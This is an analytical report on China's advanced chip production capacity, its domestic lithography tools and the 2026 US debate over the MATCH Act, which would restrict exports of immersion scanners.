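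The table also shows why Huawei moved to smaller dies for the 950. A wafer gives more than three times as many good ones.

A TechInsights analyst wrote, in a comment quoted by 3DTested, that the firm expects N+3 to have "significant yield challenges" because its wires are tightly packed. The analyst inferred this from the dimensions. None of these yields comes from factory data.

### What 90 scanners could print

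AEI estimates how many advanced chips China could make with the scanners bought in 2024. Most of these scanners can expose 275 to 330 wafers an hour. Running around the clock at 275 an hour, one scanner makes 2.4 million passes a year, and 90 scanners make 217 million.

A 7 nm wafer goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and Fedasiuk and Torres add that a fab must double- or quadruple-pattern about a dozen critical layers. Without those extra passes, 217 million passes would be enough for 2.7 million wafers. Quadruple-patterning 12 layers raises the count to 116 passes per wafer and lowers the total to 1.9 million wafers. AEI estimates "several million" wafers, which is at or above the top of this range.

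The effects of some of these assumptions partly cancel out. No scanner runs at its rated speed all year, and at 65% of that speed the estimate drops to between 1.2 and 1.8 million wafers. But the 80 steps probably already include the repeated exposures, because Samsung's 7 nm process had about 80 masks before EUV reduced the number. Older machines can also print many of the coarser layers.

The assumption that all 90 scanners make 7 nm chips is a bigger problem. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimate SMIC's entire capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. At 65% of rated speed, 37 to 53 of the 340 or more scanners in the country could handle the 2026 capacity of 720,000 wafers a year. Most of the others must be printing memory and older logic. China makes about two-thirds of the world's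 28 nm chips, which also need immersion.

AEI's narrower claim is much better supported. Huawei's reported target for 2026 was up to 1.6 million Ascend dies, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. At the yields in the 70% column, this requires about 31,000 wafers if all the dies are for the 950 and about 113,000 if they are for the 910C. Two to nine scanners could expose that many wafers, so scanner time is a small part of what limits Ascend production.

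### Whose dies are in the Ascend chips

Until 2025, Huawei's output of AI chips was a poor measure of SMIC's production, because TSMC had made many of the dies. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million TSMC dies in violation of export controls. They estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly the single-die 910B, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were the two-die 910C. They reject a much lower reported figure of 200,000.

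Those shipments needed between 2.0 and 2.2 million dies in total. Even if a fifth of the chips failed in packaging, TSMC's dies alone could have covered both years. SMIC made some Ascend dies in this period, but we cannot tell from the shipment figures how many.

The 950 is a better test, since SMIC makes it. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | Dies needed |
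|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Ordinary low-power DRAM | 1.5 million |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 240,000 with Chinese HBM, 80,000 with smuggled HBM | 640,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 860,000 |

On these numbers, SMIC has to supply about 2.1 million good N+3 dies for the 950 in one year. The remaining TSMC stockpile can go into the 910C. Epoch AI bases its estimate mainly on available memory, and its smuggling figure is speculative.

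Huawei said in September 2026 that it had deployed more than 1,000 systems based on the 910C, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). At 384 chips per system, that is at least 384,000 chips, which is consistent with the estimates but only a weak check on them.

The 1.5 million Ascends have about as much computing power as 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a chip from 2022. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in the same year as the Ascends.

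### Memory, phones and slow production

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked DRAM dies placed beside the processor. An accelerator without it spends much of its time waiting for data. The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, but by then Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for 1.6 million of them.

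Patel and colleagues expected a severe shortage once the stockpile ran out. They forecast that CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, would produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascends, although the supply of logic dies would have allowed more than 5 million. Huawei got around part of the problem by designing the 950PR for slower memory that CXMT already made in quantity. Half of the Ascends in Epoch AI's estimate are 950PRs. They are less useful for the stage in which a language model generates its answer, which depends heavily on memory speed.

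Huawei's managers also complain about chip production. Eric Xu, one of its chairmen, said in September 2026 that the company could not meet demand even in China and had no plans for a full international launch of its AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Yu said a few weeks later that phones and Ascend chips draw on the same very limited advanced capacity.

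Phones probably take the larger share of the wafers. At the yields in the 70% column, 40 million phone processors a year would need about 125,000 wafers, compared with 42,000 for the 2.1 million Ascend dies. Together they would use less than a quarter of the 720,000 wafers that Patel and colleagues' capacity estimate implies for 2026.

Slow production explains some of the difference. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware. The chips Huawei receives in 2026 therefore come from wafers that SMIC started between May 2025 and April 2026, when it had less capacity. Other chip designers also compete for the wafers. Tom's Hardware reports that one of them, Cambricon, is aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026. But these factors don't seem to explain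 the whole difference, and SMIC's real capacity or yields may well be lower than estimated.

More fabs may soon make these chips. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Hua Hong group on government orders. Huawei is also building its own fabs.

### Room to shrink further

Quadruple patterning with immersion can reach a pitch of 19 nm, and SMIC's tightest wires are at 32.5 nm, so the optics still allow China's chipmakers to shrink further. David Dai of the broker Bernstein told The Economist that they "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have, which may be closer to the truth as a commercial judgement.

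Ahmad and Wagner sketch a possible next process, N+4. Cell height would shrink from 228 to 198 nm and gate pitch from 57 to 54 nm, giving about 138 million transistors per mm², level with TSMC's 5 nm process of 2020. The M2 pitch would have to shrink from 40 to about 35 nm. Double patterning would then need a k1 of 0.245, just below the physical limit, so SMIC would have to use quadruple patterning for this layer too. M1, at a pitch of 36 nm, would be almost exactly at the limit, as Intel's 10 nm process was. Ahmad and Wagner expect these changes together to make the step to N+4 harder than the step from N+2 to N+3.

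For a further process, N+5, they suggest moving the power wiring to the back of the wafer. This would free space on the crowded front side and could raise density to about 164 million without packing the wires closer together. Epoch AI expects SMIC to introduce both processes over the next five years, but expects its chips to stay at roughly half the density of TSMC's best throughout that period.

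Huawei has begun stacking two layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The first such chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, went on sale in the Mate 90 phones in October 2026. Bùi reports on an early teardown in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*. Huawei says the design raises density by 54% and cuts power by 41%. It measures density per area of the finished chip, so the gain comes from the second layer, not from smaller transistors. Each chip also uses more wafer area, a drawback for a company short of wafers. Stacking is riskier still for large dies, because both layers have to work, and Huawei does not plan a folded Ascend until 2030.

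## China's own lithography tools

An export control on a type of tool works only while the buyer cannot make an equivalent. By late 2026, the Chinese toolmaker SMEE said it was making i-line and KrF scanners in volume, and Chinese fabs were testing the country's first immersion scanners. Engineers in Shenzhen had also built an EUV prototype, but it had not yet printed a chip.

After a maker announces a new machine, it delivers the machine to a fab, which must test it before using it in volume production. News reports often don't distinguish between these stages. ASML's immersion scanners took about four years to go from first images to volume production. The table shows which stage each Chinese tool has reached, next to a current foreign machine of the same type.

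| Tool type | Chinese tool | Resolution and overlay | Foreign machine for comparison | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-line | SMEE SSB800 | No figures found | ASML XT:400 series: 220 nm, overlay 20 nm | Volume production, according to SMEE |
| KrF | SMEE SSC800 | 110 nm, overlay 15 nm | Nikon's current KrF scanner: overlay 15 nm | Volume production, according to SMEE |
| Dry ArF | SMEE SSA600 series | 90 nm class | Nikon NSR-S333F: 65 nm, overlay 4 nm | Volume production claimed in 2025, few known sales |
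| ArF immersion | Aishengna, from Yuliangsheng's prototype | 28 nm class, overlay undisclosed | ASML NXT:1980Fi: 38 nm, overlay 2.5 nm | Under test |
| EUV | Shenzhen prototype | No wafers exposed | ASML NXE:3800E: 13 nm | Laboratory prototype |

### I-line and KrF

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), founded in 2002, is China's oldest maker of lithography machines. I-line tools are the only type it has sold steadily, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, and most of its machines have been used for chip packaging. In 2025 SMEE moved its packaging-machine business into a new company, AMIES, and kept the business of making machines that print the chips themselves.

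Even in i-line, SMEE had only 4% of world sales in 2024, according to CSET, which used revenue figures that toolmakers report to TechInsights. China's share of lithography tools for advanced packaging fell by two percentage points between 2019 and 2024.

SMEE showed a model of its new scanner platform at a trade fair in Shanghai in November 2026. *重大突破！我国新一代光刻机模型亮相* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 21世纪经济报道, names the two versions on sale as the SSB800 for i-line and the SSC800 for KrF. Both have two wafer stages, as ASML's scanners do, and SMEE says that more than 90% of the key parts are Chinese. *China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*, a report in the state newspaper Global Times, also reports SMEE's claims that its machines have processed more than 10 million wafers on customers' production lines and run more than 92% of the time.

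These claims are plausible but modest. An ASML i-line machine working at 65% of its rated speed exposes about 1.3 million wafers a year, so eight would reach 10 million in a year. If SMEE's 92% measures the same thing as the 97% availability of immersion scanners, its machines are down for about 58 hours a month, compared with 22 for the immersion scanners. SMEE also says its machines match foreign rivals in imaging but are still catching up in overlay and throughput.

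The best evidence on China's KrF tools is a December 2025 contract in which the science ministry agreed to pay SMEE about 110 million yuan ($16 million) for an SSC800/10. TrendForce's *China's SMEE Reportedly Wins RMB 110M Lithography Tool Contract Amid Domestic Push* (2025) cites Chinese trade media that identified it as a KrF machine with a resolution of 110 nm and an overlay of 15 nm, despite rumours that it was a scanner for the 28 nm node. ASML's current KrF model has the same resolution and Nikon's has the same overlay, though Nikon measures overlay between different machines and the reports do not say how SMEE measures it. The price is above ASML's average of about €12 million for dry and i-line tools, so SMEE does not seem to be competing on price, although the contract may also pay for development.

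SMEE had already sold a KrF tool in the early 2010s, which brought in about $50 million before the company dropped it for lack of interest. Chinese fabs could buy better machines from abroad then and still can, because no current export control covers KrF scanners as a type.

Chinese tools made up 18% of Chinese fabs' lithography purchases in 2025, compared with more than 40% for etching and deposition, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. The lithography figure is probably a share of machines bought, not of money spent. ASML sold about €8 billion worth of systems to China that year, so an 18% share by value would mean Chinese toolmakers sold nearly €1.8 billion worth. That is hard to reconcile with CSET's finding that they made almost no gain in the world market up to 2024.

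### Dry ArF

SMEE built a prototype of its SSA600 dry ArF scanner in 2011 and said in May 2025 that the machine had entered volume production. But AI Futures Project finds negligible sales, and the platform SMEE showed in 2026 covers only i-line and KrF. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to run a domestic lithography machine in its fab. SMEE's newer claims about i-line and KrF contradict that, but it may still be nearly true of dry ArF.

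In September 2024 China's industry ministry listed a better dry ArF scanner in a catalogue of equipment it wanted fabs to adopt. Its stated resolution of 65 nm equals that of Nikon's newest dry scanner, but its permitted overlay error, up to 8 nm, is twice as large. TrendForce's *China's MIIT Unveils Latest Domestic DUV Equipment, Faces Challenges for 40nm Processes* (2024) puts the overlay needed at 3 nm for a 10 nm process and 2 nm for 7 nm, and expects unmanageable yields if a fab uses this scanner for multiple patterning.

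An overlay error of 8 nm makes dry ArF a weaker fallback for a fab without immersion scanners. At the 64 nm wire pitch of the 16 nm node, a cut can shift by 16 nm before it damages the pattern, so the overlay error uses half of that margin, and etching and other steps add further error. At a 40 nm pitch, the margin is 10 nm and the overlay error uses 80% of it.

### Immersion scanners under test

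SMEE was the first Chinese company to promise an immersion scanner. It planned to introduce the SSA/800-10W, a machine for the 28 nm node, by the end of 2023. That December, a state-backed investor in SMEE announced the machine in a social media post, then removed all mention of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese company claims chipmaking tool breakthrough*. No fab is known to have used the machine.

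Yuliangsheng got further. It was founded in 2022 and belongs to SiCarrier, an equipment maker with close ties to Huawei. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner, and compared the design to ASML's NXT:1950i of 2009. Yuliangsheng had reportedly delivered three machines for testing by the end of 2025.

In July 2026 The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun producing immersion deep-ultraviolet lithography tools, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cited one unnamed source in identifying the company as Aishengna, which had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. The first customers are SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT.

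Reports disagree on whether the machines have arrived. Reuters expected deliveries during 2026, but two days later DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered its first five. Those five would have been the whole year's output, delivered by July, even though delays at local suppliers were holding back production. They may include Yuliangsheng's earlier test machines. Either way, the fabs still have to qualify the scanners, so the "mass production" in most headlines describes the toolmaker's plans better than the fabs' use of the machines.

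Aishengna has not published its scanner's overlay or throughput. Tom's Hardware compares the scanner with what it calls ASML's flagship, but the figures it gives, 2.5 nm overlay and 330 wafers an hour, are those of the NXT:1980Fi, a mid-range model. ASML's best scanners have about half that overlay error. The NXT:1950i, whose same-machine overlay is just above the 2.4 nm limit, is a more useful comparison. If the Financial Times was right to compare Aishengna's machine with the NXT:1950i, the machine does not yet replace any scanner that the overlay limits keep out of China. It would matter far more if all immersion scanners were banned.

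The numbers are small compared with ASML's roughly 130 immersion scanners a year, but 20 machines would exceed the 11 that Nikon sold in its 2024 financial year. If they worked well, 25 scanners running at the NXT:1950i's 200 wafers an hour and 65% use would make about 28 million passes a year. At 80 to 116 passes per advanced wafer, that is enough for 245,000 to 356,000 wafers, or a third to a half of SMIC's estimated 7 nm capacity for 2026. But the machines may not be able to hold the overlay that 7 nm needs, hour after hour. JP Morgan's analysts said in July that overlay, yield, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs decide whether a tool is fit for volume production.

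A domestic scanner also does not make a domestic production line. Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines* reports that some critical parts still come from Japan. Other gaps appear in Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*:

- Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the resist for ArF immersion.
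- Beijing RSLaser's ArF laser is a prototype for scanners at the 90 and 65 nm nodes.
- The Chinese machines that coat and develop the resist have reached the 28 nm node, while Tokyo Electron of Japan holds about 90% of the world market.

Governments could therefore still restrict parts and materials after China learned to assemble the scanner itself.

### The EUV prototype

The EUV machine is much further from use. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a prototype that former ASML engineers completed in early 2025 in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. It fills nearly an entire factory floor and generates EUV light, but it had made no working chips when Reuters published the article in December 2025. The government wants it to make chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

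The team built its EUV prototype with parts from old ASML machines, components bought through intermediaries and restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. The prototype shows that Chinese engineers can assemble such a system, but not that Chinese suppliers can provide the parts for more of them. Optics are the weakest point, because the team has struggled to obtain mirrors like those Zeiss makes for ASML. A research institute in Changchun got the EUV light into the prototype's optical system, but the optics still need a lot of work.

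Public figures for the light source come from separate research groups, and it is unclear whether the Shenzhen machine uses their designs. Tom's Hardware reports that a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts, compared with roughly 600 in ASML's production machines. ASML's light sources passed 100 watts between 2011 and 2017. Another group, led by the former ASML researcher Lin Nan, converts 3.42% of its laser's energy into EUV light, while a commercial source needs about 5.5%. Neither figure measures how long the source can run before tin or other debris spoils its mirrors.

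### When could China match ASML?

AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts progress in AI, published a forecast with The Substrate in June 2026. The forecast is for when fabs will use Chinese lithography machines in large-scale commercial production, not when the first machine will work. The two milestones are immersion scanners good enough for 7 nm chips and EUV scanners good enough for 5 nm.

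It uses two methods, both based on ASML. The industry method starts with the year China began working on a technology and adds the time the world's toolmakers took to get from that stage to commercial use. The product method matches China's best machine to the most similar old ASML machine, and assumes that China will need as long as ASML did to get from there to the milestone.

| Milestone | Method | Time it took before | Start in China | Forecast |
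|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm immersion | Industry | 30 years, from the first KrF stepper (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm chips (2018) | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 2032 |
| 7 nm immersion | Industry | 27 years, from ASML's first KrF tool (1991) to TSMC's 7 nm chips | SMEE's first KrF tool, 2011 | 2038 |
| 7 nm immersion | Product | 8 years, from ASML's 2007 scanners to the NXT:1980Di (2015) | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
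| 7 nm immersion | Product | 11 years, from ASML's 2007 scanners to TSMC's 7 nm chips | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2036 |
| 5 nm EUV | Industry | 23 years, from EUV LLC (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm chips (2020) | "Made in China 2025" plan, 2015 | 2038 |
| 5 nm EUV | Industry | 23 years, from EUV LLC to TSMC's 5 nm chips | Huawei's move into chip tools, 2021 | 2044 |
| 5 nm EUV | Product | 12 years, from a 2008 demonstration tool to TSMC's 5 nm chips | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
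| 5 nm EUV | Product | 14 years, from a 2006 demonstration tool to TSMC's 5 nm chips | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

Both methods give a central estimate of about 2035 for immersion. For EUV, the central estimate is 2038 by the product method and 2041 by the industry method, so AI Futures Project's summary, the late 2030s, is closer to the product method's estimate.

The weakness of the industry method is that a country that already knows its target could go faster than the industry did. For most of the 27 years toolmakers took to reach 7 nm, their customers wanted 250 nm or 65 nm chips, and the tools improved as fast as those customers required. Even so, the method fits China's progress so far quite well. ASML shipped its first dry ArF tool seven years after its first KrF tool, and its first immersion scanner six years after that. At the same pace, SMEE's 2011 start would have given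 China dry ArF tools in 2018 and immersion tools in 2024. SMEE claimed volume production of dry ArF tools only in 2025, the year SMIC began testing an immersion scanner, so China has so far been slightly slower than ASML.

The product method's dates depend on which ASML machine best matches the 2025 prototype. AI Futures Project matches it to ASML's 2007 scanners. If the prototype is already equivalent to the NXT:1950i from 2009, both immersion dates move two years earlier, to 2031 and 2034.

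Others expect faster progress. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV tools and pre-commercial EUV tools by 2030. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also named 2030, arguing that China is very good at high-volume production and that a few years make little difference. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang thinks China will develop its own advanced lithography chipmaking tools* calls this too optimistic and says Chinese fabs are unlikely to use domestic immersion scanners widely before 2028 or 2029. ASML's chief executive said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind.

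Part of the disagreement is about definitions. ASML had EUV machines that could be called pre-commercial from 2006 until 2019, so Patel's forecast for EUV and the Chinese government's target can both come true without contradicting AI Futures Project's forecast. ASML's machines took about 11 years to go from the first EUV test chips to volume production at TSMC. If the Shenzhen machine makes its first chips between 2028 and 2030, the same interval would put volume production between 2039 and 2041.

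The main disagreement is over how much faster China can develop these tools than ASML did. China knows which approaches failed, such as the xenon ASML tried in its light source before switching to tin. It can hire ASML's former engineers, take apart the scanners it owns and, AI Futures Project argues, steal designs by hacking. The state pays for work that has no commercial case yet, and AI may speed up software development and simulation. Export controls add to the pressure on fabs to buy domestic tools, and since the end of 2025 China has required them to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers.

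The main obstacle to developing China's own lithography tools is its fabs' limited experience. ASML's main customers could tell a scanner fault from an etching fault, which is harder for Chinese fabs with less experience at advanced nodes. Those fabs also get better yields when they can use an ASML scanner instead of a domestic one. China's suppliers of lenses, lasers and resist start from a weaker position than Zeiss or Trumpf did. In March 2026, a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of several other Chinese chip companies called the country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak". Yet they joined a proposal for stable production at 14 nm and a trial 7 nm line with only domestic equipment, apparently by 2030.

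That proposal fits large-scale 7 nm production in the early 2030s, the early end of AI Futures Project's range. This seems the best guess for immersion, because SMIC already knows how to make 7 nm chips and would only have to change the scanner. It can also accept lower yields than ASML's customers would. Chinese engineers have no comparable experience with EUV. A ban on all immersion scanners could begin to lose its effect on 28 nm chips before 2030 and on 7 nm chips a few years later, while the block on EUV should remain effective until the late 2030s.

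## The dispute of 2025 and 2026 over where the line should be

In April 2026 Republicans and Democrats in the US Congress proposed the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would replace the overlay limits with a ban on China buying any immersion scanner, however old its design. By early December it was close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill. The Dutch government and ASML oppose it. SemiAnalysis argued in 2023 that controls would have to cover dry ArF and some KrF machines too.

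### The text of the MATCH Act

As first introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) covers all immersion scanners "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". Officials would have to refuse licences to export them anywhere in China. The ban exempts existing fabs owned by companies based elsewhere, so Samsung and SK hynix could keep equipping their memory fabs there. The bill also covers several etching and deposition tools, including those that make the vertical connections in stacked memory.

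Stricter rules would apply to plants that the bill calls "covered facilities". A supplier would need a licence to send these plants any item subject to American law, and officials would refuse the licence. Covered facilities include Chinese fabs that make advanced chips and every plant of SMIC, Huawei, the chipmaker Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, whatever it makes. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) names these five companies as especially important to China's military-civil fusion policy, and the House bill adds ten equipment makers, including SMEE. Both bills also cover the plants of all Chinese toolmakers, which would cut off the foreign parts used in Chinese scanners.

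Under the bill, American officials would first ask the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries to adopt the same controls. If a country did not do so within 150 days, the Commerce Department would apply American controls to its companies' exports. The bill would give the United States jurisdiction over any foreign machine that contains an American part or a chip made with American technology, which includes practically every scanner. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes this as an expansion of the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American law to foreign goods made with American technology. Washington could also restrict how foreign toolmakers use essential American components, such as Cymer's lasers.

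The Senate bill gives the administration more room to hold back. Before acting against an ally, officials must certify that they have exhausted diplomacy and that more delay would materially harm national security. The House bill requires only a list of the countries that have not complied. In June the House bill's sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, filed a softer version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), for the defence bill.

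| Provision | House bill, April | Senate bill, April | House amendment, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners covered | All immersion, EUV | All immersion, EUV | Set by entries on the US control list |
| Time for allies to comply | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Licences to export scanners to China | Refuse | Refuse | Presume refusal |
| Servicing | Licence, refuse | Licence, refuse | Licence only |
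| Chinese chipmakers covered by name | SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT, YMTC | The same five | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, where US controls already restrict them |
| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years |

The June amendment refers to three entries on the US control list and does not mention immersion. Two of the entries, 3B001 and 3B993, concern lithography machines, and the amendment leaves out clause f.1.b.2 of 3B993. In 3B001, the main lithography entry, the clause with that number contains the overlay limits. 3B993 probably has the same structure, in which case only the wavelength and resolution tests remain, and they cover every immersion scanner with a numerical aperture above 1.07.

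### From committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended bill on 22 April by 36 votes to 8, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). By then the sponsors had made concessions on other equipment, but Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reported that the reduced version kept the countrywide restriction on immersion scanners.

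Supporters then tried to attach the MATCH Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. In July the Senate's planned package of amendments included it, according to *Tech* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks. Democrats blocked debate on the defence bill that week because of its cost and the war with Iran, so the delay had little to do with export controls on scanners. Zhang's *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (2026) reports that on 12 November the chairmen of three House committees asked Congress to pass the MATCH Act through the defence bill.

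Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the supporters needed, and he agreed on 3 December. Eastland, a Bloomberg reporter, wrote the next day that the final negotiations had changed little in the bill, except that they replaced an outright ban on toolmakers servicing restricted machines with a requirement to get American permission. The final text was not yet public. Both houses still had to pass the defence bill and the president had to sign it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

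Allies would have about eight months to comply, according to *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, an Economist article reprinted by Hindustan Times. That is consistent with either the House amendment's 240 days or the Senate's 150 days plus the full extension. If President Trump signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the 240 days would end in late August 2027. Chinese fabs could stockpile in the meantime. They would add 26 immersion scanners at the rate of roughly 40 a year they seem to have bought recently, or nearly 60 at the 2024 rate.

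The White House has asked Congress to exempt equipment for older chips, according to Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece against the bill. Rob Jetten, the Dutch prime minister, plans to raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December. The Dutch trade minister has said that if the bill passes, the Netherlands will ask the administration not to enforce it.

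The table compares this ban with the other possible limits. For each, it shows the best scanner a Chinese fab could still buy without a licence and the finest logic chipmakers have made, or could probably make, with such machines.

| Limit | Best scanner still available | Finest logic in volume |
|---|---|---|
| EUV only | NXT:2150i, overlay below 0.9 nm | SMIC's N+3, between TSMC's 7 and 5 nm |
| Present overlay limits | NXT:1965Ci, overlay 2.5 nm | About 14 nm, by Graphein's estimate |
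| All immersion | Dry ArF, resolution 65 nm | 45 nm, by Intel |
| Dry ArF and KrF as well | I-line, resolution 220 nm | 350 nm |

The right-hand column applies to a fab that starts without better machines. SMIC already owns some, so a new limit would affect it much less than the table suggests.

### EUV only

Until 2023, governments controlled only EUV. That limit is the cheapest to maintain, because ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China and has no EUV sales there to lose. It also requires only one supplier country to cooperate, and China is unlikely to have a commercial replacement before the late 2030s. Even the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), which wants much tighter rules, calls the lithography controls broadly effective at keeping the most advanced machines out of China. AEI estimates China's output at 1 to 2% of the capacity of the American-led chip industry.

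But that low output also reflects the controls on other equipment, on memory and on the newest immersion scanners. Going back to an EUV-only limit would let SMIC buy those scanners again, which would help it considerably. SMIC's tightest wires have a pitch of 32.5 nm, so a cut can shift by about 8 nm before it damages the pattern. An overlay error of 2.5 nm uses up 31% of that margin, while an error of 0.9 nm uses 11%. The newer scanners also expose more wafers an hour, which matters when a layer needs four passes. An EUV-only limit therefore makes sense only if a government is content for China's advanced chips to be expensive rather than scarce.

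### The present overlay limits

The Dutch government and ASML defend the existing rules partly because older immersion scanners make ordinary chips. China produces about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics. The Economist argues that without new DUV machines China could not expand this production, and that supplies of both these chips and older memory chips would tighten. Manufacturers hope Chinese output will bring down memory prices, which are very high.

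The resolution formula supports the claim that 28 nm chips normally need immersion. Their tightest wires have a pitch of about 90 nm. An immersion scanner can print these wires in one exposure at a k1 of 0.31, but a dry ArF scanner would need a k1 of 0.22, which is physically impossible. A fab could still print them on dry scanners with double patterning, at a comfortable k1 of 0.43. A ban would therefore make expansion at 28 nm slower and more expensive. The rules on covered facilities are a bigger danger to supply, because SMIC and Hua Hong make many ordinary chips in plants that would lose parts and servicing under the April bills.

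ASML would also lose a large market. China provided 29.1% of its total sales in 2025, or about €9.5 billion, according to Zhang. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives 33%, which is probably China's share of machine sales alone. ASML expects the share to fall to about 20% in 2026, but its total sales are growing fast enough that this would still be nearly €9 billion.

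ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned of a 14 to 15% loss of revenue and a 16 to 17% loss of operating income. IO+ attributes these losses to a servicing ban, but they are too large to come from servicing alone. IO+ says the usual estimate of ASML's revenue from servicing machines in China is $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, which is 2 to 3% of the €44 billion to €45 billion in total revenue ASML expects in 2026. A loss of 14 to 15% would be €6.2 billion to €6.7 billion, so Dassen's figure must include lost sales of most of the immersion scanners ASML sells in China.

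*ASML Aktie*, on a German investor website, points out that ASML could offer the freed delivery slots to other customers, since it expects demand to exceed its capacity in 2027 and 2028. That would help less than the order book suggests, because much of the excess demand is for EUV machines, and chipmakers waiting for those cannot use immersion scanners instead. Applied Materials of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan depend on China even more than ASML does.

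Dassen also argues that a ban would speed up China's own toolmakers. Their share of chipmaking equipment sales in China has already risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to an estimate from the broker Bernstein in Hindustan Times. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, replies that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push ASML out anyway. China's rule that new fabs buy half their equipment at home supports his argument. Still, a ban would make Aishengna's immersion scanner, which seems to be about as good as ASML's 2009 model, the best new one a Chinese fab could buy, and SMIC would have to help make it work.

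The third Dutch objection is about who decides. The foreign ministry calls the bill's reach into other countries "unacceptable" and prefers to judge each export separately. Amuse on X makes the same case from the American side, citing the Dutch decision in 2024 to take over licensing of the NXT:1970i and 1980i from the United States. It argues that a president who can accept partial offers will get more of them. Its hypothetical example is an offer from Jetten to end servicing at several advanced plants at once in return for case-by-case licences for older fabs, which the MATCH Act might not allow Trump to accept.

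These objections are reasonable, but they do not show that the overlay limits work. A fab that keeps each wafer on one chuck of an uncontrolled NXT:1965Ci can match the overlay of a group of controlled NXT:1980Dis. China had also bought many of the scanners covered by the limits before they were introduced. The Dutch approach depends on how strictly officials judge each buyer, and the government does not publish those decisions.

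### All immersion scanners

The argument for a total ban starts with sales to China. Moolenaar's investigation found that five leading American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers increased their equipment sales to Chinese state-owned companies from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024. CNAS calls the gap between American and allied rules a loophole, and its figures imply that about 90 immersion scanners went to China in 2024. The Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026) proposes that China should not be able to buy "chokepoint" tools that it cannot build itself. Immersion scanners fit that description until Aishengna's machines pass their tests.

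Ricketts also wants fair competition for American toolmakers, which lose sales to foreign rivals when only the United States restricts exports. That argument applies to etching and deposition tools. No American company makes immersion scanners, so a ban on them would not restore any American company's lost sales.

A ban on all immersion scanners would be much easier to apply than an overlay limit. Anyone can check whether a scanner puts water under its lens, but overlay depends on how the maker measures it, a software setting can worsen the stated figure, and a fab can improve it by scheduling wafers differently. A ban would also end the arguments over which fabs make only older chips.

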